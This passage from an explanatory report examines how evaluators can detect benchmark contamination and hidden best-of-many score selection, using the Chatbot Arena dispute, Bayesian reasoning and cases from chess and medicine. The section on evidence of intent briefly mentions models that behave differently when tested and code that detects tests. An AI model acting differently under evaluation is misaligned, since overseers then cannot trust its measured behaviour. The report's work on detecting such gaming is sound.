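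Fresh data protects against choices that nobody counted. An evaluator with 1,000 benchmark questions can search freely among 500 of them, write down the exact test it will use, and only then look at the other 500. If 34 of the 480 pairs pass the screen on the first 500 questions, only those 34 are tested on the rest, and Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0015 instead of 0.0001.

Shihab and colleagues go further and split the items into three sets, one each for building the detector, estimating its power and running the audit. They also set two criteria in advance for a general claim about sample sizes, but then found that they couldn't evaluate one of them as written. A trial run on simulated data would catch such a flaw before the evaluator commits to the criteria.

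Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how much a second look helps. They studied a different question, whether a model's errors concentrate on certain kinds of task, but they faced the same danger of picking out a chance result. To learn how large a difference chance can produce, they shuffled the labels that mark, say, which questions are long, and called these shuffled patterns decoys. If $D$ of $K$ decoys and $R$ of $L$ real patterns pass a threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

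$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}.$$

They chose the lowest threshold that kept this estimate at 10% or less. They then reported a pattern only if held-out questions showed a difference of at least ten points in the same direction.

To count false reports, they shuffled the model's errors to remove any real pattern, and repeated this 50,000 times for each of three data sets. The table gives the chance of at least one false report.

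| Data set | Benjamini–Hochberg (10%), first stage | After the held-out check | Decoys, first stage | After the held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled task | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The held-out check removed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the false reports. Decoys did worse than the standard method throughout, partly because there were too few of them. On LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the final rate from 8.4% to 3.7%. An evaluator with valid p-values has no reason to prefer decoys.

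But most contamination detectors don't supply valid p-values. For these, the evaluator could use decoys, writing 12 private question sets that no model has seen and running all 40 models on them. If the detector flags 30 of these 480 model-set pairs and 50 of the pairs with public benchmarks, about 60% of the flags on public benchmarks are probably false. The estimate is more accurate the more closely the private sets match the public benchmarks.

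Models known to be clean serve a similar purpose, and they can expose errors that no correction for multiple comparisons would catch. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases, because rewording had made the questions harder. The gap was around 12 standard errors, so nearly every clean model would have failed even Bonferroni's test. Subtracting the clean models' gap solved the problem. But an evaluator needs many clean models to show that the false positive rate is small. Xiao and Cheng's controls for legitimate training included only two models, and two passes are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models, with none flagged.

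The evaluator should publish every test it ran, including those that found nothing, so that readcan apply their own correction. A second team should repeat the confirmatory test with its own code and, where possible, its own comparison questions, because reusing a flawed comparison set would reproduce the first team's error.

### What strictness costs

These precautions let gamed models through. If a single test at the 5% level would catch a case of gaming 80% of the time, its power falls to 11% at Bonferroni's threshold for 480 tests. If 20 of the 480 pairs are gamed, the uncorrected audit flags 16 of them along with 23 clean pairs, while the corrected audit flags about two of them and almost never flags a clean pair. Splitting the questions in half lowers the power further because each half gives a weaker signal. Only about 6% of gamed pairs would be flagged in both the screen and the confirmation.

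Critics can fairly object that a rule that misses 18 of 20 gamed pairs protects the companies it should expose. Using more questions would catch more of them, but restoring 80% power at the stricter threshold takes more than three times as many questions, and a public benchmark has a fixed number.

An evaluator needs the strict threshold only if it names a company on the basis of a wide search alone, and it has better options than loosening that threshold. It can report, without naming anyone, that it found 39 flags where 24 would be expected by chance. If the tests were independent, an excess that large would occur about two times in a thousand, so it is good evidence that some models were exposed. The evaluator can also use the flagged pairs to decide where to write a matched twin or which developers to ask for training records. Or it can test one model on one benchmark, chosen for a reason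 unrelated to the score and with the analysis fixed beforehand, and keep the full 80% power.

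## Can outsiders show that a developer picked its best score from many private tries?

A developer that publishes only the best of many private scores misleads readers, as does an evaluator who publishes only the most striking of 480 results. Tests for whether a model saw the questions in advance can't detect this selection, because a developer can do it without seeing the questions. The fullest evidence so far comes from Chatbot Arena, where critics counted the private model versions in 2025 but could not see their scores.

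### Why the best of several scores is too high

Every test score is partly luck, since a model would do slightly better or worse on another run or another sample of questions. Suppose Larkspur tests $N$ versions of Heron that are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$. Chance adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each result. The version with the highest score was probably lucky, so on average that score is too high:

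$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma.$$

The multiplier $c_N$ is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, about 2 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If $\sigma$ is one point, choosing the best of ten versions adds about 1.5 points, and choosing the best of 27 adds about two. Most of the gain comes from the first few tries, and after that the size of $\sigma$ matters much more than the number of versions.

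Larkspur could remove the excess by retesting the winning version and publishing only the new result, because the luck in the first test would not carry over.

### Counting the private models

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. If two models have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the probability that a voter prefers the first is

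$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

A 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead means just under 52%. After $n$ votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes.

Developers could enter an unreleased model under a code name, learn its rating privately and withdraw it. To count these models for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled 5,864 of the site's match-ups from January to March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. They attributed 10 private models to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories. A smaller sample from a separate leaderboard for models that handle images added 16 more for Meta.

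The count is good evidence, but it isn't exact. A model's answer about its maker can be wrong, or one company may have built the model on another company's. Two private models from Nvidia identified themselves as Llama Nemotron, and several of the leaderboard's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from four answers or fewer, including two from a single answer. The sample could also have missed models that appeared in few match-ups, and 14 private models remained unidentified. The leaderboard's organizers did not dispute the number in their reply.

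Even an exact count would show only that Meta had the opportunity to pick its best score. Some of the 27 variants may have been successive drafts or candidates for different products, and Singh and colleagues never saw the variants' final scores.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere develops competing models, and the study began when its staff noticed that one of their models appeared in few match-ups. The paper discloses all this. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check the paper's estimates, but it gives little reason to doubt the list of private models, because the researchers published each code name with examples of the answers that identified its maker.

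### The dispute over 100 points

Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much a developer gains from private testing. They drew the true ratings of the developer's versions from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and recorded the highest. Testing ten versions raised the highest rating by about 100 points.

The organizers, who now call the site Arena, rejected this figure in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the distribution arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. Their own simulation, starting from real Arena data, gave a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They added that this gain would fade as new votes came in.

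Arena was right about the simulation. A 100-point gain from ten versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the chance error at 3,000 votes. If all the versions are equally good, the best of 50 should gain about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. An appendix to the revised paper gives 17.7 points, but its approximation, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, is about a quarter too high for 50 versions. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck adds to the best score, and they disagree mainly about versions that differ in quality.

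The table shows how much the best of 27 versions would gain on average if each received 3,000 votes, under different assumptions about how much the versions really differ.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Total gain (points) | Part due to luck | Part due to choosing a better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 40 | 81 | 2 | 79 |

The more the versions differ, the more the developer gains by choosing, and the smaller the share of that gain that is luck. The gain can be large, but fresh votes would confirm most of it because voters do prefer the chosen version. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, while Singh and colleagues call the same gain a bias that never vanishes.

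The fairer description depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure. For someone who wants to know which released model Arena's voters like best, the lasting part of the gain is not inflation. It can still mislead someone who treats the ranking as a measure of general ability, because the developer has selected for these voters' tastes. It can also mislead someone comparing developers, because a developer that enters 27 versions can outrank one whose models are better on average but that enters only one.

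Singh and colleagues tried to measure how narrow those tastes are by training a model on Arena data. Its win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected, fairly, that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers and that the reported 112% gain in win rate didn't apply to the live leaderboard. The experiment suggests that developers can improve at Arena's kind of prompt without improving elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many points they would gain from human voters.

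If the private votes still count, new votes also shrink the excess due to luck more slowly than Arena's reply suggests. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the excess remains, so 13 points falls only to about 8. Reducing the excess to a tenth of its original size would take 27,000 new votes.

### Two identical models

Singh and colleagues also tested private selection on the live site. They entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers that they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

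Arena replied that the paper omitted the confidence intervals, which overlapped. It gave the scores as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20. The gap is roughly one standard error, which is what chance would produce between identical models. But this doesn't refute the paper's point. The two models are equally good, so a developer that publishes the higher-scoring one gains from chance. The experiment shows that this can happen, though a single pair can't show how much developers usually gain.

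In another test, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If their margins of error were like those of the smaller model, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, which suggests that voters really did like one version more. Researchers would need many such pairs to estimate the spread that the simulation had to assume.

### Which claims survived

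The paper accused the leaderboard of having an "unstated policy" that let selected developers test many versions. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which ran the leaderboard at the time, did tell readers that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, but it didn't mention that a developer could test several versions of a model at once. Arena conceded the omission when it promised to state this explicitly in future.

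Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This answer is weaker than it looks, because Cohere had entered several of those models for the study itself and the comparison leaves out Meta and Google. Smaller developers may also not have known they could test privately. Cohere's staff say they learned of it only when they questioned the organizers in late 2024. Still, this shows that some developers used private testing more than others, and perhaps that some didn't know about it, not that Arena refused anyone.

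The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to the 8.8% figure for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. In the revised paper, fully open-source models account for 8.8% of the site's data, and models that anyone can download under more restrictive licences account for another 29.7%. The total, 38.5%, is close to Arena's figure.

The claim of a 100-point gain held up least well. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 differing versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, but the main text still gives 100 points from ten. When Singh and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, the text of their slides described the private testing and the live experiments but did not include the 100-point figure.

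Arena first responded, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). This did not resolve the central complaint. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that a company can release whichever version scored highest. He asked for a footnote to each top score giving the number of versions tested and their results.

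Arena changed several rules after the dispute. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena told all developers that they could test several versions, and promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. By the following spring, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) offered only "a fraction of the data", which makes outside checks harder. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after release. It also requires a developer that offers a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, a sensible safeguard after Meta's special version of Llama 4.

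Developers can still withdraw private versions, and Arena's policy doesn't commit it to publishing how many there were or how they scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

### How many hidden tries could a lead survive?

An outsider who doesn't know how many versions a developer tried privately can ask how many it would take to explain a published lead. Under a Bonferroni correction, a lead of two standard errors remains significant at the 5% level if the developer tried at most two versions, and a lead of three standard errors does if it tried at most 37.

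Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, refine this calculation by accounting for how similar the versions are, which Bonferroni's correction ignores. If two versions get the same questions right and wrong, the second adds little chance of a lucky score.

Their method starts from the assumption that all $k$ versions are exactly as good as the rival model, which is the case where an innocent rival is most likely to lose to luck. It then calculates the probability that the best version would still lead the rival by more than $m$:

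$$\Pr(\text{lead} > m) = 1 - E\big[q(G)^k\big], \qquad q(G) = \Phi\big((m-G)/s\big), \qquad s^2 = 1-\rho_w.$$

$m$ is in units of one model's standard error, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the chance errors of any two versions. $G$ is the chance error that all the versions share relative to the rival. It has a mean of zero and a variance of $1 + \rho_w - 2\rho_b$, where $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a version's chance error and the rival's. The rest of each version's chance error is its own and has a standard deviation of $s$. For a given $G$, $q(G)$ is the probability that one version stays below the lead, and $q(G)^k$ is the probability that all of them do. The formula averages $q(G)^k$ over $G$ and subtracts the result from one to give the probability that at least one version exceeds the lead.

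The evaluator raises $k$ until the probability passes 5%. The largest $k$ before that is the most hidden versions the lead can survive. In Yang and Chen's example, a lead survives 17 hidden versions if every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. At that correlation, it would not survive 27. The evaluator can't tell from this result how many versions the developer actually tried.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average on six benchmarks. They compared each model with the next one down, and in 391 of the 394 comparisons the lead was too small to be significant even if the developer had tried only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, compared with the 1.64 required for significance. Chance could therefore explain most one-place differences without any hidden selection. Neighbours on a long list are bound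 to be close, so the top models could still be better than those far below.

The models in first, second and third place had the three significant leads. The third-place lead is no longer significant if the developer tried three or more versions. The second-place lead remains significant with 27 versions under Bonferroni's correction, although Yang and Chen's own model can't assess it at the correlation they assumed. Whether the first-place lead remains significant depends on how similar the hidden versions were. The table includes Yang and Chen's allowance for uncertainty in the other inputs.

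| Lowest correlation between hidden versions | Most hidden versions the first-place lead survives |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more |

An outsider can't observe this correlation, and even someone with access to the models can get very different values depending on how they calculate it. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The correlation was 0.90 across all the questions, but only 0.46 for a leaderboard average that weights the two benchmarks equally, where most of the chance error comes from the smaller benchmark. It rose to 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. An evaluator could make the same lead look more or less reliable by choosing which of these values to use.

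The method also assumes that the developer chose its candidates before seeing any results. Arena shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, so a developer may well build its next version from what it learned about the last one, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Similarity between versions also offers less protection on Arena than on a fixed benchmark, because each version faces different voters and prompts. Two identical models with no randomness in their answers get the same score on a fixed set of questions, but the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B got different scores on Arena.

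### What the logs would add

Without private records, an outsider can sometimes show that private versions existed. For example, 20 of the models attributed to Meta each gave at least eight answers that named Meta or Llama. An outsider can also test whether a published lead is too small to be convincing if the developer made a given number of hidden tries. Neither finding shows that the developer chose its best score, and Yang and Chen stress that a lead that fails this test is no evidence that hidden testing took place.

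A drop in the rating after release would be more direct evidence. If Meta's 27 versions were equally good and the company published the one with the luckiest score, its rating from fresh votes alone should be about 13 points lower. With 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after, a test at the 5% level would detect that fall only about 40% of the time. Ten times as many fresh votes would raise that to roughly 70%. But if the versions' true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, luck would account for only about 4 points of the best score, and the test would usually miss the fall. A real fall could also have another cause, such as a change in what voters ask.

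Arena could settle much of the question itself. Its records should show which developer entered each code name, when testing began and ended, how many votes the model received, and what it scored. Comparing those records with the released model would show whether the developer had published its highest scorer, and rating the released model on new votes alone would show how much of its score was luck.

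The rest of the evidence would have to come from the developer's records, which should show what each version was for, whether the company set its list of candidates before it saw any ratings, and how it chose the one to release. Even a complete log of 27 tries would not prove an intent to mislead, because choosing the version that users like best is ordinary product development.

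## How strong should the evidence be before a developer is named?

Evaluators calculate a p-value by assuming the model is clean, so it is not the probability that the developer gamed an evaluation. The probability that a flagged model is contaminated also depends on how common contamination is and how often the test detects it.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models are contaminated, and a test with 80% power flags 400 of them. If the test's false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 475 of the 9,500 clean models, so a flagged model has only a 46% chance of being contaminated (400 out of 875). If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the test flags nine or ten clean models, and the chance rises to 98%.

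Bayes' rule gives the same answers in a form that makes it easier to add evidence:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{contaminated})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean})}.$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. It is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for the first test and 0.80/0.001 = 800 for the second. The odds that the accusation is true are 1 to 19 before the flag. After the flag, they are 16 to 19 with the first test, a probability of 46%, and 800 to 19 with the second, a probability of 98%.

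Reading a p-value as the probability of innocence is the prosecutor's fallacy. In November 2023 the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated, because Nakamura's 45.5 points from 46 fast online games seemed too improbable. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) estimated a 99.6% probability that Nakamura had not cheated. Chess.com, which hosted the games, generated nearly 2,000 reports on his play and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026).

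The 98% figure holds only if the evaluator knows the false positive rate. If there is a 10% chance that the comparison questions are so badly matched that the test flags every model, clean or not, the probability of contamination falls from 98% to 30%. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw lowers it to 79%. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because even with a nominal false positive rate of one in a million, a 1% chance of the flaw would limit the probability to 81%.

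Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests wrongly flagged unseen items resembling the training data up to several thousand times as often as unseen items in general. They compare this to firearms examiners, whose false positive rate was 0.02% in studies where the right gun was always among the choices and 1.5% in a study where it might be missing. They conclude that a membership test can guide an investigation but should not be the only proof in a prosecution.

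The likelihood ratio of 800 is also an average over all the results the test would flag. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a result that only just crosses the 0.1% threshold has a ratio of about 83, which puts the probability of contamination at 81%.

| Share of models contaminated | 5% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate | 0.1%, with a 10% chance that the test flags everything |
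|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 89% | 8% |
| 5% | 46% | 98% | 30% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% | 89% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the answer depends on the claim. Exposure to a popular public benchmark may be normal, since OpenAI found signs of it in models from all three companies it checked. Published scores that outsiders can't reproduce look rarer, since Epoch AI found no significant overstatement in the scores of eight developers. Deliberate inflation must be rarer than inflation in general, because some inflation comes from carelessness.

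Critics of this method call the starting probability subjective. An evaluator can answer them by publishing the likelihood ratio and showing what it implies for several starting probabilities. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) found that simple models of alleged cheating in bridge and baseball gave extremely high likelihood ratios, which would overwhelm any reasonable starting probability, but AI evaluators rarely have evidence that strong.

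### Counting the same evidence twice

Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the first test flags Heron, and a former Larkspur employee who doesn't know about the test says the company trained on the benchmark. If such a tip is ten times as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, the combined ratio is 160 and the probability rises from 46% to 89%.

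A second detector that uses the same comparison questions may add no new evidence. If so, an evaluator who counted it as another factor of 16 would report a probability of 93% when the evidence supports only 46%.

Errors of this kind helped convict a Dutch nurse, Lucia de Berk. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) recount the case in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report commissioned by a section of the Royal Statistical Society. There was already gossip about de Berk at the hospital when a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. A court convicted her in 2003, and after an appeal in 2004 she stood convicted of seven murders and three attempted murders.

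At the trial of the nurse Lucia de Berk, a criminologist put the probability that so many deaths would occur on her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked. But a product of p-values shrinks with each one added, even when nothing is wrong. Ten hospitals with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 each would give about 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who multiplied the p-values from ten benchmarks would make the same mistake. Statisticians also criticized the criminologist's model and the hospital's data collection, and the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

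Green and colleagues describe how evidence can be counted twice before anyone calculates a p-value. If a pathologist calls a death suspicious because he knows the suspect was on duty, the court counts her presence twice. They recommend keeping such facts from specialists until they have recorded their conclusions. The same problem arises when someone reading Heron's transcripts for signs of cheating already knows that Heron is the suspect.

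The report also advises investigators to state the size of an effect along with its p-value, to explain what the p-value does not mean, and to measure other possible causes before blaming a person. It recommends that the panel guiding an investigation be independent of both the suspect and the employer. The report addresses medical cases and leaves others to judge whether its advice applies elsewhere. Most of it transfers well to AI, but the base rates are very different. Nurses and doctors who murder patients are so rare that even with evidence that has a likelihood ratio of a million, coincidence may still be the better explanation. Contaminated models are far more common, so the same evidence makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

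Two other medical cases show that statistics can justify an investigation but may not be enough to prove guilt. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was the primary nurse on duty during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 100 trillion, but the judge acquitted her because nothing connected her to a criminal act. In Britain, colleagues of the doctor Harold Shipman noticed an unusual number of deaths among his patients. The police at first found too little to charge him, but they later discovered altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives, and a court convicted him of 15 murders on that evidence.

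### How chess set its thresholds

Chess officials had to decide how much statistical evidence is enough to punish someone. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built the method used by the International Chess Federation (FIDE). His model uses a player's rating to project how often the player would choose the move a chess engine rates best in the positions that arose, and how serious the player's mistakes would be. The method then compares this projection with the player's actual moves and expresses the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player did better than the model expects from fair play.

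In two cases from 2015 and 2016, FIDE's ethics commission used statistical evidence of cheating for the first time, and said that without it the evidence might not have been enough for a conviction. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) now set these thresholds:

| Evidence | z-score required | Frequency in fair play |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone, online | 4.25 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Statistics alone, in person | 5.00 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
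| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 | about 1 in 160 |

The threshold is higher for in-person games because cheating is rarer there. In his slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan estimates that 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 players cheat online and 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 cheat in person. He considers a performance that would occur by chance about once in 30,000 times. Dividing 30,000 by 100 gives odds of cheating of about 300 to 1 online. Dividing it by 10,000 gives only 3 to 1 in person, which he considers insufficient. This shortcut assumes that every cheat would play that well. If only half did, the odds would be half as high.

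At a z-score of 2.50, the statistics add little on their own. For an in-person game, other evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 6,000 to bring the odds of cheating to 100 to 1. Finding a phone hidden in the toilet might be strong enough evidence, unlike a rival's suspicion.

When a player exceeds the threshold for cases based on statistics alone, FIDE presumes cheating and the player has to prove innocence. An AI evaluator can't fairly shift the burden this way, because most contamination detectors have no reliable false positive rate, whereas Regan can check his model against huge numbers of games by rated players. FIDE also treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing better than their rating. An accusation based only on a model scoring higher than expected would be unfounded under the same rule.

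The method's most public test came after the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann in September 2022, withdrew from the tournament and later accused him of cheating. Regan told the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, The Spectrum, that Niemann had matched the computer's moves 71% of the time, about ten percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does. But the moves were easy to find, and the model projected 69%, so Niemann was only about one standard deviation above expectation. Someone who compared the 71% with the usual rate would have mistaken almost negligible evidence of cheating for strong evidence.

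In October 2022 Chess.com published a 72-page report saying that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. It relied on statistics and other evidence, such as signs that he had switched windows during play. Niemann had already admitted some online cheating. Chess.com reported no direct evidence that he had cheated in person. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed his antitrust claims and declined to decide the defamation claims. The parties settled that August, so no court ruled on whether the accusations were true. Chess.com stood by its report and let Niemann play on the site again. Carlsen acknowledged that the report contained no conclusive evidence of cheating in person.

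### Standards of proof and the cost of mistakes

In most civil cases, courts require a claim to be more likely true than false. Lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence. US federal agencies use the same standard for research misconduct. Many American states require clear and convincing evidence for fraud, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid attaching numbers to these standards, but commentators often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or 95%.

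Sports tribunals use a standard of proof called "comfortable satisfaction", which FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) place between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Yet the 2024 rules put it at 99% to 99.9%, which is higher than people usually demand for a criminal conviction. The high threshold makes sense if it allows for errors in the model that the z-score doesn't include.

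An evaluator can derive its own threshold from what mistakes cost. If $P$ is the probability that the accusation is true, publishing has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and silence has an expected cost of $P\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Publishing is the cheaper choice when

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If a wrong accusation and a missed case are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong accusation about Heron's chemistry score would do four times as much harm as a missed case, the threshold is 80%. If the test instead measures whether Heron helps people make poisons, a missed case might be four times as harmful as a wrong accusation, which lowers the threshold to 20%. The 30% probability from the test with doubtful comparison questions would justify publication at the 20% threshold but not at the 80% threshold.

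Larkspur could fairly object that a 20% threshold allows up to four in five accusations to be wrong. The evaluator can address this by using milder wording. "Do not rely on this safety score until someone has repeated the test" gives users most of the protection they need and harms an innocent company much less than "Larkspur faked its safety test". The charge of fakery has some extra value, since a company that lied about one safety test may have lied about others, but it also causes most of the harm if it is false. If that harm is 19 times the extra value, the evaluator should be at least 95% sure before adding the charge.

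The formula should count the harm a mistake does to everyone, not only to the evaluator. Some of that harm persists even after the accused has replied. Brown (2026) reports in *Chess federation suspends former world champion* that the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky denied Kramnik's allegations but said that people still assumed the worst when he started doing well. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If another week of testing could settle the question, waiting may do less harm than either mistake.

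### Evidence of intent

Scores are rarely evidence of intent, because a developer that carelessly trained on the test questions is about as likely to get a given inflated score as one that did so dishonestly. This is true however large the inflation is and however small the p-value.

Internal messages are the best evidence if they show that someone knew the score was inflated before the company published it. Code that detects a test and changes the model's behaviour is also strong evidence, because it has few honest uses. An evaluator should check what the code does, since a developer may detect tests only to keep them out of its usage statistics. If the model behaves differently when tested but there is no such code, the evidence is weaker, because training alone can produce that difference.

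Concealment matters when it goes beyond ordinary secrecy. Keeping training data private protects a trade secret, but deleting logs after an evaluator asks for them, or giving a false answer about them, is harder to excuse. Insiders can supply evidence that outsiders lack if they say what they saw themselves and how they know it. Yann LeCun's remarks about Llama 4 were valuable but may have been second-hand.

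Repeated errors in a developer's favor are weaker evidence of gaming than they may seem. Developers look for bugs when a score is disappointing and celebrate when it is high, so the errors that survive tend to raise scores even at an honest company. Five such errors in a row are therefore more likely than the 1 in 32 chance they would have if careless errors were equally likely to raise or lower a score. Repetition becomes much stronger evidence if the company makes the same error again after someone has pointed it out.

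### When the developer refuses to show its records

The best argument for a lower standard is that developers hold the records that would settle the matter and can refuse to show them. If evaluators may accuse a developer only when they have internal evidence, the most secretive developers will be the least likely to be accused.

This is unjust, but a lower standard would be a poor remedy, because innocent companies also refuse, whether to protect trade secrets, to meet privacy obligations or because their lawyers are cautious. Suppose 90% of guilty companies and 80% of innocent ones would refuse to show their training data. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and raises the probability of guilt from 46% to 49%. Refusing a narrower request would be stronger evidence. If Larkspur only had to let an auditor search its data for 1,000 questions in confidence, and 90% of guilty companies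 but just 20% of innocent ones would still refuse, the ratio would be 4.5 and a refusal would raise the probability from 46% to 79%. The evaluator would need some basis for the 20%, such as how other developers answered the same request.

FIDE's rules allow a player to be punished for refusing a search, but they list refusal as a separate offence from cheating. AI developers generally have no similar duty to outside evaluators. If a developer refuses access that it promised or that the law requires, an evaluator can report the refusal as a separate finding. Otherwise, the evaluator can say that the developer declined, that no outsider has verified the score, and that buyers should give the score less weight.

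An honest developer may be unable to explain its own score, which is different from refusing to explain it. When the judges asked the nurse Lucia de Berk why so many patients had died on her shifts, she had no answer. Independent experts later found many possible causes, including a management decision to move babies with birth defects to her ward. One reason for the apparent excess may even have been that she was conscientious, because she noticed deaths sooner and stayed beyond her shift.

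Accusers should also show their records. In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about Naroditsky, David Navara and other players. Its disciplinary commission couldn't assess his method because he hadn't fully disclosed it, and found that his failure to cooperate with investigators was a separate violation. Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

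### A standard for each claim

The higher of the five levels of claim need stronger evidence, because a mistake there does more harm. They are also harder to establish, because uncertainty accumulates. An evaluator might be 90% sure that a score is inflated, 90% sure that the company is responsible if it is, and 90% sure that the company acted deliberately if it is responsible. That evaluator should be only about 73% sure of the whole accusation.

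The percentages below are judgments based on the cost rule. They apply to the whole claim, after allowing for doubt about the test.

| Claim | How sure the evaluator should be | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | More likely than not that the gap isn't the evaluator's own error | Repeated runs, the developer's settings where known, and a margin of error |
| Exposure | About 80% | A test with a known limit on false alarms, or long and unusual passages that the model reproduces word for word |
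| Inflation | About 90%, or less for a warning about a safety test | A matched twin or a repaired test, other models as controls, and an estimate of the points gained |
| Responsibility | About 90% | Everything required for inflation, a specific duty, and records or admissions showing that the company failed in it |
| Intent | At least 95% | Evidence of what people at the company knew, from a source that doesn't depend on the scores |

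## What do disputes over research misconduct teach?

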